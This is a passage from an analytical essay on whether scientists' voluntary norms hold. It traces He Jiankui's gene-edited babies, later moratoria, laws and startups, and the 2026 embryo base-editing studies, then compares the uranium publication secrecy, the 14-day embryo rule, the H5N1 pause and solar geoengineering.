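| Rudolf Jaenisch, MIT | Heard of the idea before any pregnancy | Said it was "nuts" and heard nothing more |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | Heard in January 2018 that a trial had ethics approval | Argued against it for up to 45 minutes and assumed he had succeeded |
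| William Hurlbut, Stanford | Knew of the ambition but not that the trial had begun | Tried over several meetings to slow him down |
| Pei Duanqing, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Heard of the implanted embryos a few months before the news broke, according to two unnamed sources | Strongly criticised the work, according to the same sources; declined to discuss it with Cohen |

Porteus and Pei had helped write the National Academies' report, and Jaenisch had campaigned against human cloning in 2001. They knew the norm well, and most of them stated it to He Jiankui in person or in writing, but none of them alerted the public.

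Private criticism stopped Paul Berg's experiment in 1971 because Berg was willing to be talked out of it. He Jiankui also consulted people, but by the time he met Porteus he had already tried and failed to transfer an edited embryo. He had also learned to manage his critics. Jaenisch heard no more from him after objecting, and Hurlbut, who kept talking to him, did not learn that the trial was under way.

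The meeting with Porteus took place about nine months before the twins were born. If Porteus had gone public then, he might have prevented the transfer that led to their birth. "My regret is I didn't go public," he told Cohen in *After last week's shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies*. People who first heard in April 2018 were too late to prevent the first pregnancy but could still have prevented the second.

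He Jiankui's confidants had understandable reasons to keep quiet. Scientists usually treat what colleagues tell them about unfinished work as confidential, and anyone who leaked it risked a reputation as a troublemaker. There was also no obvious office to call about an experiment in another country. Chen and colleagues accept all this but still hold the confidants partly responsible, because professional codes oblige scientists to report serious misconduct. They also point out that the project closed as soon as the news came out. I find no good answer to this in the confidants' public statements. Their best defence is that several of them did not know an embryo transfer had taken place.

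### How the secret came out

The project came to light because of a journal's registration rule. *Nature* will consider a clinical trial only if the researchers have registered it publicly, so on 8 November 2018, after the births, He Jiankui posted a description of his trial on the Chinese registry. A reporter found it, and MIT Technology Review published the story on 25 November, two days before a second international summit on gene editing was due to open in Hong Kong. Within hours, He Jiankui announced the births by video.

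The need to publish had discouraged cheating during the recombinant DNA pause, but it did not deter He Jiankui and only exposed a breach that nobody could undo. He seems to have expected the paper to make him famous, and he had some reason to hope it would be published. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reports that *Nature* first judged the manuscript worth sending to reviewers, and dropped it only after SUSTech disowned the work. *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, then asked 11 experts to assess it. One of them, Church, says the journal rejected it in January 2019.

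### His defence and his sentence

In his videos, He Jiankui described the editing as "gene surgery" that had "removed the doorway" through which HIV enters, as quoted in *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*. He presented it as a way to spare children the stigma their fathers had suffered, and rejected editing for intelligence or skin colour as "not love". Over dinner in Hong Kong, Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had co-chaired the National Academies' committee, asked whether he understood the principles in the committee's report and in the Nuffield Council's. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he replied. Charo thought that he was sincere and that he saw himself as another Robert Edwards, the IVF pioneer whom many people condemned before he won a Nobel Prize.

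By January 2019 he had retreated a little, conceding in an email to Hurlbut that he had "pushed too quickly" without an open discussion with regulators, scientists and the public, but not that the experiment itself was wrong.

Disapproval came quickly after the news broke. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) reports that 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the affair a major blow to their country's research. The *People's Daily* deleted an article that had celebrated a historic breakthrough. He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company.

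On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, he was sentenced to three years in prison and fined 3 million yuan. One collaborator received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan, and the other received a suspended term of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan. The court relied partly on the fact that none of the three had a doctor's licence, so it is uncertain how the same law would have applied to a licensed fertility specialist.

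The prison sentences were a far heavier penalty than Martin Cline faced for his unapproved gene therapy in 1980, which lost him grants and a leadership post. Cline told Cohen in 2018 that his experiment had set the field back by several years. But the Chinese state imposed the prison sentences after an international scandal. Before the scandal, it had left the matter to guidelines that no court could enforce.

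The foreign confidants fared much better. SUSTech's president accused Quake of giving instructions on the experiment and its publicity, but Stanford reviewed the conduct of Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus and cleared all three without publishing its evidence. Rice was still investigating Deem at the end of 2019.

### A rogue, a failed system or a loose norm?

Chinese investigators blamed He Jiankui personally, for pursuing fame and evading supervision. Greely, in *The Ethics And Potential Of Editing Humans*, calls this account of a rogue experiment the "official story". Much of it is probably true. Someone swapped the blood samples, the ethics approval was at best irregular, and He misled people who were trying to advise him. The deceptions even suggest that some gatekeepers were doing their job, since He would not have needed to fake approval if he had expected to get it honestly.

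But the investigators published no documents and did not give their names, and blaming one man suited his university and the officials who had promoted him. Two other people were also convicted, ten names are on the manuscript, and about sixty outsiders had some idea of what he was doing. Church said he had "an awful lot of company" for a rogue. Deception explains how the project got past the clinic, but not why people he had told the truth stayed silent.

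Baltimore, who chaired the Hong Kong summit, blamed "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", and later told *Science* that the central problem was that "we had no authority to stop him". The first remark fits the evidence better than the second. As Baltimore pointed out, biologists had no international authority over recombinant DNA in 1974 either, and as far as he knew everyone kept to the agreement. Many of the people able to do those experiments had signed the letter asking for the pause, or knew someone who had. He Jiankui had signed nothing, and his standing in China did not depend on the scientists who met in Napa. In 2018 a few members of the scientific community had information about He Jiankui's work but did not use it.

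Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, look instead at the norm itself. They note that He Jiankui had spoken at meetings on the ethics of heritable editing and cited the National Academies' report in support of his work. They quote the Nuffield Council's conclusion that there are "moral reasons" to secure the conditions for heritable editing. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and the son of William Hurlbut, similarly told Cohen that scientific leaders had failed to draw a clear enough line and then found it convenient to blame a rogue.

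Members of the National Academies' committee reject this. Richard Hynes, its other chair, called it "straining the facts" to find any licence for the experiment in their report, and he is right about the text. The experiment did not meet the report's conditions, because HIV infection is not an inherited disorder, safe alternatives existed, and no effective regulator was supervising the trial. It did not meet the 2015 conditions either, since the safety problems were unsolved and there was no societal consensus in favour. Greely (2019) counts the violation of "a strong global consensus" among the experiment's faults.

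The dates also suggest that the softer reports did not cause the experiment. According to the Guangdong investigators, He Jiankui began assembling his team in June 2016, eight months before the National Academies' report. By the time the Nuffield Council published its report, the twins' mother was well into her pregnancy. Charo questioned whether a call for a moratorium would have stopped him, and it probably would not have.

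A flat prohibition might still have changed how other people behaved. When He Jiankui told Porteus that an ethics panel had approved the trial, Porteus had to argue about medical need and openness. Quake could tell him to go through the proper review, as though reviewers might approve the trial. If the rule had been that nobody may start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, there would have been nothing to review, and anyone he confided in would have known that the trial broke the rule. This is speculation, but it fits William Hurlbut's later comment that people "weren't clear what to do".

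The best-supported explanation for why nobody stopped the experiment is therefore that He's confidants kept quiet, and the conditional norm probably made it easier for them to do so. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit kept the norm conditional. In their closing statement, quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, they said that the risks were still too great for clinical trials, but that it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them.

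## Has the norm against gene-edited babies held since 2018?

As of early October 2026, the only confirmed births of gene-edited children are the three from He Jiankui's trial. Others could have gone undetected, because an edited baby looks like any other and a clinic selling the procedure privately would have no reason to register a trial, the step that exposed He. As far as anyone knows, the norm has held for nearly eight years. How much the norm itself contributed to this depends on what other obstacles there were.

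### A plan in Moscow

The best-known plan for a second attempt came from Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow. In June 2019 he told *Nature* that he wanted to disable CCR5, the gene He Jiankui had targeted, in embryos and transfer them to women with HIV who responded poorly to drugs. Such women can infect their children during pregnancy or birth, so Rebrikov had a better medical argument than He Jiankui, whose patients could have used sperm washing to avoid infecting a child. Rebrikov soon turned to inherited deafness. If both parents have two faulty copies of a gene called GJB2, every embryo they conceive will also have two faulty copies, so they cannot use embryo screening to have a hearing child. Critics replied that deafness does not threaten life and could not justify unknown risks to a child.

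Rebrikov announced his plan in advance and said he would not transfer an embryo without official permission. In October 2019 the Russian health ministry called the clinical use of embryo editing premature, and he has not announced a transfer since. His request for permission from a body that could refuse it mattered more than criticism from abroad, which had not made him give up the idea.

### Five years, ten years or "at this time"

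In March 2019 Eric Lander, then head of the Broad Institute, and 17 colleagues from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on the clinical use of heritable gene editing. Emmanuelle Charpentier signed, and so did Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 pause. They wanted governments to pledge voluntarily not to allow any such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, examined the medical and ethical case openly, and found broad agreement among its people. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

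The NIH supported the call for a moratorium, but some leading scientists did not. Jennifer Doudna declined to sign and thought the proposal largely repeated what scientists had been saying for years. David Baltimore disliked the word "moratorium" because it suggested firm rules that would be hard to change as the science improved. Others asked who would enforce a moratorium and who would decide when to lift it.

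Baltimore's objection is weak against this proposal, since the general halt would have expired on its own. The question about enforcement is harder to answer, because the plan contained no penalties and a government willing to tolerate embryo editing could have declined to make the pledge. Governments never collectively adopted the plan.

The American national academies and Britain's Royal Society convened an international commission, which reported in September 2020. Its members concluded that nobody should try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without introducing unwanted ones. They recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child who was genetically their own. They also proposed an international channel for reporting suspicious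 projects, which the people who knew about He Jiankui's trial had lacked.

In July 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for governing all human genome editing. It recommended a registry of research and a way for whistleblowers to raise concerns. The framework was advice to governments and institutions, and the WHO could not punish anyone who ignored it.

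Statements against heritable editing then became stronger. The organisers of the third international summit, held in London in March 2023, concluded that it "remains unacceptable at this time" because neither the safety standards nor the governance were in place. In May 2025 two professional societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members treat patients by altering somatic cells, and a scandal over gene-edited babies could damage that business too. This self-interest may make their support for the norm more dependable.

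### How much of the restraint is law

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky, Katie Hasson and Timothy Krahn, is the most thorough count of national rules. It covered 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96.

| Policy on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Countries |
|---|---|
| Prohibited without exceptions | 70 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 |
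| Expressly permitted | 0 |
| No clear prohibition among the countries with relevant policies | 21 |

*New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, a July 2026 CNN report by Hunt, still uses the first figure, referring to "the law in 70 countries". But the survey counted guidelines and professional codes as well as statutes, so a court could convict someone in fewer than 70 countries. For example, the survey included China's 2003 principles, which no court could enforce.

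An amendment to China's criminal law took effect in March 2021, making it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo if the circumstances are serious. The penalty is up to three years in prison, or up to seven in the worst cases. Before then, prosecutors had to rely on the charge of practising medicine illegally, which might not have applied to a licensed fertility doctor.

In 2024 South Africa issued national ethics guidelines for health research that included conditions for heritable editing, and Baylis and Hasson warned that the country might have become the first to expressly allow the practice. The guidelines did not make it legal, because ethics guidance cannot override a statute, and one of the conditions was compliance with the law. The National Health Act forbids manipulating the genetic material of embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being".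 Lawyers disagree about whether that phrase limits the ban to cloning, in which case that section did not ban heritable editing before the guidelines either, or whether heritable editing is still a crime.

The US Congress has never made it a crime to create a gene-edited child. Since late 2015 it has instead relied on a rider, a condition attached to the annual bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) describes using edited embryos to make babies as illegal, which is roughly true in effect.

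Before testing a new drug or biological product on people, a sponsor must apply to the FDA for an exemption from the rule against distributing unapproved products. The exemption normally takes effect after 30 days unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money acknowledging any application that involves a heritable change to an embryo, and treats the application as never received. The 30-day period therefore never starts, and no trial can lawfully begin.

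The rider contains no penalty for scientists. Anyone who went ahead without an exemption would risk prosecution under ordinary food and drug law, but a court might first have to decide whether an edited embryo is a product the FDA can regulate. Lawyers had already raised the same question about cloning. Congress also has to renew the rider every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

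The rider doesn't cover laboratory experiments on embryos that nobody intends to transfer. Private funders can pay for these experiments, though the NIH isn't allowed to.

Law therefore explains much of the restraint in the countries with the most fertility clinics and laboratories. Legislators wrote those laws mostly because they shared the disapproval of gene-edited babies, so the norm still has influence through the law. The norm has had less legal support in countries without clear rules, where a determined company would be most likely to go.

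### Companies with private money

Aleksei Mikhalchenko spent six years on embryo editing research and saw no sign that anyone wanted to use it clinically. He told Undark, for *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, that this changed suddenly in 2025, when more than one company appeared. That June, about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss new reproductive technologies. The physicist Stephen Hsu, who spoke there, predicted that future historians would mark the meeting as the moment when humans "seized control of their own evolution". The technologies discussed included editing embryos to make people smarter and stronger as well as healthier.

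Three American startups became known that year. Preventive, in San Francisco, is the best funded. *MIT Technology Review* reported that its founder, the scientist Lucas Harrington, had secured $30 million, the largest known investment in the field. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive's backers include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI. Harrington says the company will not try to make a gene-edited baby unless its research shows that editing is safe. Bootstrap Bio, a smaller firm, has shown interest in enhancement as well as disease prevention.

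The third company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie attributed the closure to "co-founder conflict", so it isn't evidence of how strong the norm is. She started Origin Genomics in New York the same month. When NPR visited in September, the company was taking stem cells from donated embryos that carried disease mutations and testing gene editors on the cells.

Tie promises independent oversight and says she only wants to help people have healthy children. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* reports that she rules out enhancing traits such as intelligence. She hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to drop the rider, an open approach very different from He Jiankui's secrecy. She was personally involved with him after his release from prison, but says he has no role in Origin.

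Fyodor Urnov, the Berkeley gene-editing scientist who had criticised He Jiankui's experiment, does not believe the companies' account of themselves. He told NPR that they were really in the business of "baby improvement", though he offered no evidence about Origin in particular. The companies' stated limits are public promises that outsiders can do little to enforce, and investors could press a company to widen its market once editing worked. The companies give up little by making these promises now, because none of them has shown that it can edit an embryo safely.

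### What the 2026 experiments found

He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. Early human embryos repair such breaks poorly and can lose long stretches of DNA or even whole chromosomes. Base editing, which David Liu and colleagues at Harvard introduced in 2016, nicks only one strand and changes a single letter. In 2025, doctors used it to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder (New York Times, 2026). Researchers had already tried it on human embryos by 2017, when *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described experiments on embryos that fertility clinics had discarded because they were abnormal.

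In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from normally fertilised embryos. The team targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, which code for a fetal form of haemoglobin. They chose these genes because other scientists had already tested the necessary editing tools in somatic cells. They injected the editor into one-cell embryos, separated the cells a few days later, and compared the damage with that caused by CRISPR-Cas9 at the same sites.

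| Damage at the target sites | CRISPR-Cas9 | Base editing |
|---|---|---|
| Large deletions | 2 of 48 tests | 0 of 151 tests |
| No DNA recovered from the site | 17 of 48 tests | 0 of 151 tests |
| Chromosome breaks | 25, in 23 cells | None, in 117 cells |

The CRISPR-Cas9 figures came from only seven embryos, but the difference was too large to plausibly be due to chance. There may also have been more damage than the tests detected, since the 17 failed tests could have failed because the cell had lost the part of the chromosome being tested.

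The embryos' development depended heavily on how the team delivered the editor. None of the 19 embryos injected with RNA instructions for making it developed beyond the first few cell divisions. About a third of those injected with the finished protein reached a later stage, and the team grew three lines of stem cells from them.

The edits were still uneven. In 13 embryos that received the protein, 61% of the 77 cells tested had the PCSK9 change in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one, and 16% had it in neither. Of the nine embryos the team could examine closely enough, seven were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all carry the same edits. One cause is that most of the embryos had already copied their chromosomes when they were injected, so the editor had four copies of the gene to change and often changed only some of them. Editing within hours of fertilisation might avoid this,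 but the team did not have enough data to tell.

Unintended edits depended on the guide, the short piece of RNA that steers the editor to its target. The PCSK9 guide was accurate, with one stray site edited in fewer than 1% of readings. The team checked 14 sites where the guide for the haemoglobin genes might cause stray edits and found them at 11, with the most affected site edited in about 37% of readings.

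The June preprint's title described editing "without chromosomal alterations". The peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Nature* on 9 September. Columbia University's more cautious announcement of the paper, *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, reports that large deletions did occur after base editing, though much less often than with CRISPR-Cas9. The later account deserves more weight because the paper had been peer reviewed. Anyone who cites the preprint as proof that the deletion problem is solved is relying on a claim that the researchers' university no longer makes.

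A team led by Kathy Niakan at Cambridge had published its own base-editing study in June. Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, disabled the NANOG gene to learn what it does. They changed a DNA letter at a point where the cell splices the gene's message together, and found that human embryos need NANOG to form the epiblast, the cells that become the fetus. According to Hunt, this team also found mosaic embryos and unintended edits. One scientist commenting for the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, warned that the work "does not demonstrate that embryo editing is safe for clinical use".

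Neither team breached the norm, because neither transferred an embryo. The funding shows how little control the NIH now has over this research. The technology transfer office of IOCB Prague, a Czech institute, and later a related foundation paid for the Columbia project, according to the institute's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair in early* (2026). In Britain, the main funder was the medical charity Wellcome, and a public research council and a cancer charity also contributed, according to the University of Cambridge (2026).

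Egli expects his findings to discourage misuse because they demonstrate the risks, but Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that she had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier and that this work restored the possibility. Both reactions are reasonable, because the studies found serious faults but also identified problems that researchers can work on in an approach that had looked hopeless.

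### Families, and the critics' reply

Advocates of embryo editing begin their case with people like Nicole Ezra, whom NPR interviewed. She has an inherited condition that fills the gut with growths that can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband, Asaf, had one embryo without the mutation, but she miscarried. The couple have given three affected embryos to the company Origin and have invested in it.

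Most couples who carry a genetic disease can use IVF and transfer only the healthy embryos. Advocates of editing argue that this leaves too few embryos. TecnoAndroid describes a Californian couple who went through three IVF cycles because the man carries a degenerative nerve disease. They obtained eight embryos with normal chromosomes, three of which were free of the disease variant, and they want three or four children. Since not every embryo leads to a birth, repairing the other five would greatly improve their chances. In rarer cases, such as Rebrikov's deaf couples, every embryo is affected, so there are no healthy ones to select.

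The second argument is that editing an embryo could cost less and correct more cells than treating a child or adult. Treatment after birth has to get the editor into enough cells of the right organ, often costs millions of dollars, and can provoke a fatal immune reaction. Undark reports Harrington's estimate that editing an embryo might cost only a few thousand dollars. If it worked, the correction would reach every cell and the person's descendants too. Tie concludes that if editing can be proved safe, it is "unethical to not pursue this research".

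Some advocates oppose prohibition itself. Madsen Pirie, in the Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies*, argues that a British ban would reserve the benefits for people who could afford to fly abroad, and that legalization would lower prices, which fell in the same way for genome sequencing. He welcomes editing for intelligence but concedes that embryo selection will come first because so many genes are involved.

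Critics reply that few people need this. Greely describes the beneficiaries as a fraction of a fraction of a fraction, and warns that people have died in the first human trials of treatments that had shown no sign of danger. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, told Hunt that a trial of a pregnancy requires an actual pregnancy and a child. She might defend editing to prevent Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood, but expects parents and doctors to slide from treatment to enhancement.

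Mosaicism is a particular problem for the advocates' best case, a couple with too few healthy embryos, because the couple would need to know that an edited embryo had been repaired. Clinics test embryos by taking a few cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta, and in a mosaic embryo those cells may differ from the ones that form the child. With current methods, a family could get a reassuring test result for an edited embryo and still have a child with the disease. This risk is much lower for an unedited embryo that tests free of the mutation.

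Advocates can fairly answer that this is a reason for more research, and Tie says she wants to do the research first. But some scientists who are open to eventual use worry about her pace. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute in London fears that Origin will rush, make a mistake and set the field back, and he thinks it is giving people false hope. Alta Charo, who questioned He Jiankui over dinner in Hong Kong, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" will come next, with clinics opening wherever the rules are loosest.

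Public opinion may not restrain companies either. Hunt reports that in a survey published in July 2026, majorities in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain supported genome editing in embryos. People who support it in principle may not accept today's error rates, but Lander and his colleagues had made broad public agreement one of their conditions for proceeding. If that condition is met before the safety problems are solved, the case against gene-edited babies will rest mainly on safety, and each improvement in the technique will weaken it.

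## What do voluntary limits in other sciences show?

The norm against gene-edited babies has not yet been tested by a technique that clearly works. Physicists, embryologists, virologists and climate scientists have also accepted limits on their work. Some could already do what they agreed not to do, while others were decades away.

### Uranium papers, 1939 and 1940

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began looking for a way to start a nuclear chain reaction. He soon feared that someone would use one to make a bomb. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and secrecy was alien to science.

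The question became urgent in January 1939, when news spread that uranium nuclei could be split. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses the physicists' papers and later interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction would need.

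Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, but Fermi reluctantly asked the journal to hold them. Szilard and his friends then built a wider agreement surprisingly quickly. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. The editor of the *Physical Review* joined the discussions, a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists offered support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

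Joliot's group was the main holdout. In early April it replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and then said it would publish. The French believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also expected someone else to break the pact and claim the discoveries, which could have cost them funding for research on nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

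The agreement collapsed within weeks, and the Columbia papers went to press. On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate was one reason scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

A second attempt at self-censorship succeeded in 1940. Szilard was still withholding one of his own papers, and he had suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications they needed to build their reputations. A government committee on uranium did almost nothing about secrecy, though at its April meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June two Berkeley physicists published an important result without noticing its connection to weapons, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

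Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the American academy of sciences. He wrote to journal editors proposing that they send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee would clear harmless papers for publication and circulate sensitive ones to a small group. It would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war. Government wartime secrecy later replaced this arrangement.

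Breit's plan was easier to carry out than Szilard's because it needed the cooperation of a few editors instead of every laboratory. It also had better timing, since German troops were defeating France as he wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Because the procedure coincided with a military emergency, it's impossible to say how well it would have worked in peacetime.

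Withholding results made a difference. Shortly before Breit's committee existed, Fermi had agreed under pressure not to publish a measurement of graphite, a possible reactor material. German scientists later got that measurement wrong and abandoned graphite. But secrecy could also attract attention, as when Soviet physicists noticed that prominent American names had disappeared from the journals and guessed why.

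### Fourteen days

The limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory was much easier to introduce. In 1979 an ethics board advising the American government proposed that researchers stop within 14 days of fertilisation. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. At about 14 days, an embryo develops the first visible sign of a body axis and can no longer split into twins. A fixed number of days also made the rule easy to check.

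Britain wrote the limit into law in 1990, and several other countries did the same. In the United States, it remained a guideline that scientific bodies and universities applied to themselves. For decades this difference had little practical effect, because no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for anything close to two weeks.

That changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped before the 14-day limit. Continuing past it would have been a crime for the British scientists, but the Americans were bound only by the guideline. The Americans' decision to stop is therefore better evidence for the norm than the previous 37 years of compliance, though it comes from a single experiment.

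The norm against growing human embryos past 14 days began to loosen in 2021, when the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, removed the practice from its list of prohibited activities. The society called for public discussion and suggested that a specialised committee could consider longer experiments case by case where the public and the law supported them. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed a limit of 28 days, but only Parliament can change the law.

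The scientific reasons to reconsider had already existed in 1979. Many birth defects arise in the third and fourth weeks, and researchers can hardly study this period in any other way. The main change was that researchers could now expect to use the extra time.

### A pause that lasted a year

In 2011 two research groups altered a deadly bird flu virus, H5N1, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. That December an American advisory board, which had no enforcement power, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* remove details from the groups' papers before publishing them.

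On 20 January 2012, leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in all experiments likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, while scientists and governments discussed the risks. The 39 signatories included Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the two groups behind the controversial studies (CIDRAP News, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, 2012). The researchers modeled the pause partly on the recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s.

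Many of the signatories were giving up experiments they wanted to do. Fouchier called it "a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that they feared a government would stop the research. The American agencies that did or funded such work, including the NIH, also promised to observe the pause. Researchers who relied on their grants would have had trouble continuing even if they hadn't signed the letter.

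People disagreed at once about how long the pause should last. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had sponsored both studies, thought 60 days was a reasonable start and said researchers worried about an open-ended halt. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, doubted anyone could agree on an international plan that quickly. He was right, and the scientists extended the pause. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice on publication, unanimously for one revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

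Later that year, three of the leading researchers argued that scientists with approval from their governments and institutions should resume the work. The signatories ended the pause in January 2013. The following month, the American health department published a framework for deciding whether to fund such experiments (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The scientists had seen a draft at a workshop in December. The pause therefore served its purpose reasonably well, since it gave officials time to write rules and ended when those rules were nearly ready.

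The framework set seven conditions for funding. The virus had to be one that could arise naturally, which was meant to stop scientists from creating a disease that would never otherwise have threatened anyone. The research also had to be important to public health and answer a question that no safer method could. A government department, rather than the agency offering the grant, had to review the proposal.

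Scientists never again reached a similar agreement among themselves. In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents with dangerous microbes, none involving experiments of this type. One group of scientists called for curtailing the creation of potential pandemic viruses until the risks had been assessed objectively. Another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and could be done safely. That October the government suspended funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses until it had a new policy, which the health department adopted in December 2017.

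The most recent US policy, issued in July 2026, goes further by barring federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (United States Government, 2026). It defines this broadly as work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of several ways and could have serious consequences for society. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding and be denied more for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy and reads it as prohibiting experiments like those of 2011.

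Other scientists see serious drawbacks in the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 will stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, warned that the policy's vague wording could make it too loose or too strict.

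The ban still depends on control of grants. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organisations would require further legislation. Universities that take federal money for the life sciences must report dangerous privately funded work, but institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures.

### Solar geoengineering and the start-ups

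Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, usually with fine particles released high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking climate scientists' decades-old taboo on studying it, and reports that the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold two years later. One respected person could weaken the norm in this small field.

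Scientists remained reluctant to experiment outdoors, and public opposition made it difficult for those who were willing. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention asked governments not to allow large-scale geoengineering until there was enough science to justify it, but the request was not binding. A Harvard team planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. Environmental groups and representatives of the Indigenous Sámi people objected, the flight was cancelled, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

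Opponents often point out that nobody has shown the technology to be safe. AI Impacts observes that this is partly because these opponents have resisted even small experiments that could provide evidence. The early recombinant DNA rules had a similar drawback, but they at least let biologists begin with low-risk work.

Private companies have paid less attention to the scientists' reluctance. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched balloons from Mexico without asking for permission. They carried far too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate, but the company went on to sell "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. Mexico responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would prohibit such experiments. In 2025 another start-up, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop particles and equipment for reflecting sunlight. It says it would deploy them only for governments.

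The two companies pose different problems for the norm. Make Sunsets had no laboratory reputation to lose, and its balloons were cheap, so the disapproval of climate scientists gave it little reason to stop. Stardust needs official customers, so governments could restrain it by refusing to buy, but its investors presumably expect at least one government to become a customer.

An academic who gave up an outdoor experiment lost a research project, which was little compared with the harm to the planet that its opponents feared. The start-ups are looking for a way to earn some of what a cooler planet might be worth. If they find one, scientists' reluctance will matter less, and any lasting limit will have to come from governments.

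### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror cell would be built from the opposite forms. Scientists have made mirror molecules for decades and hope to use them in long-lasting drugs, but nobody has made a living mirror cell.

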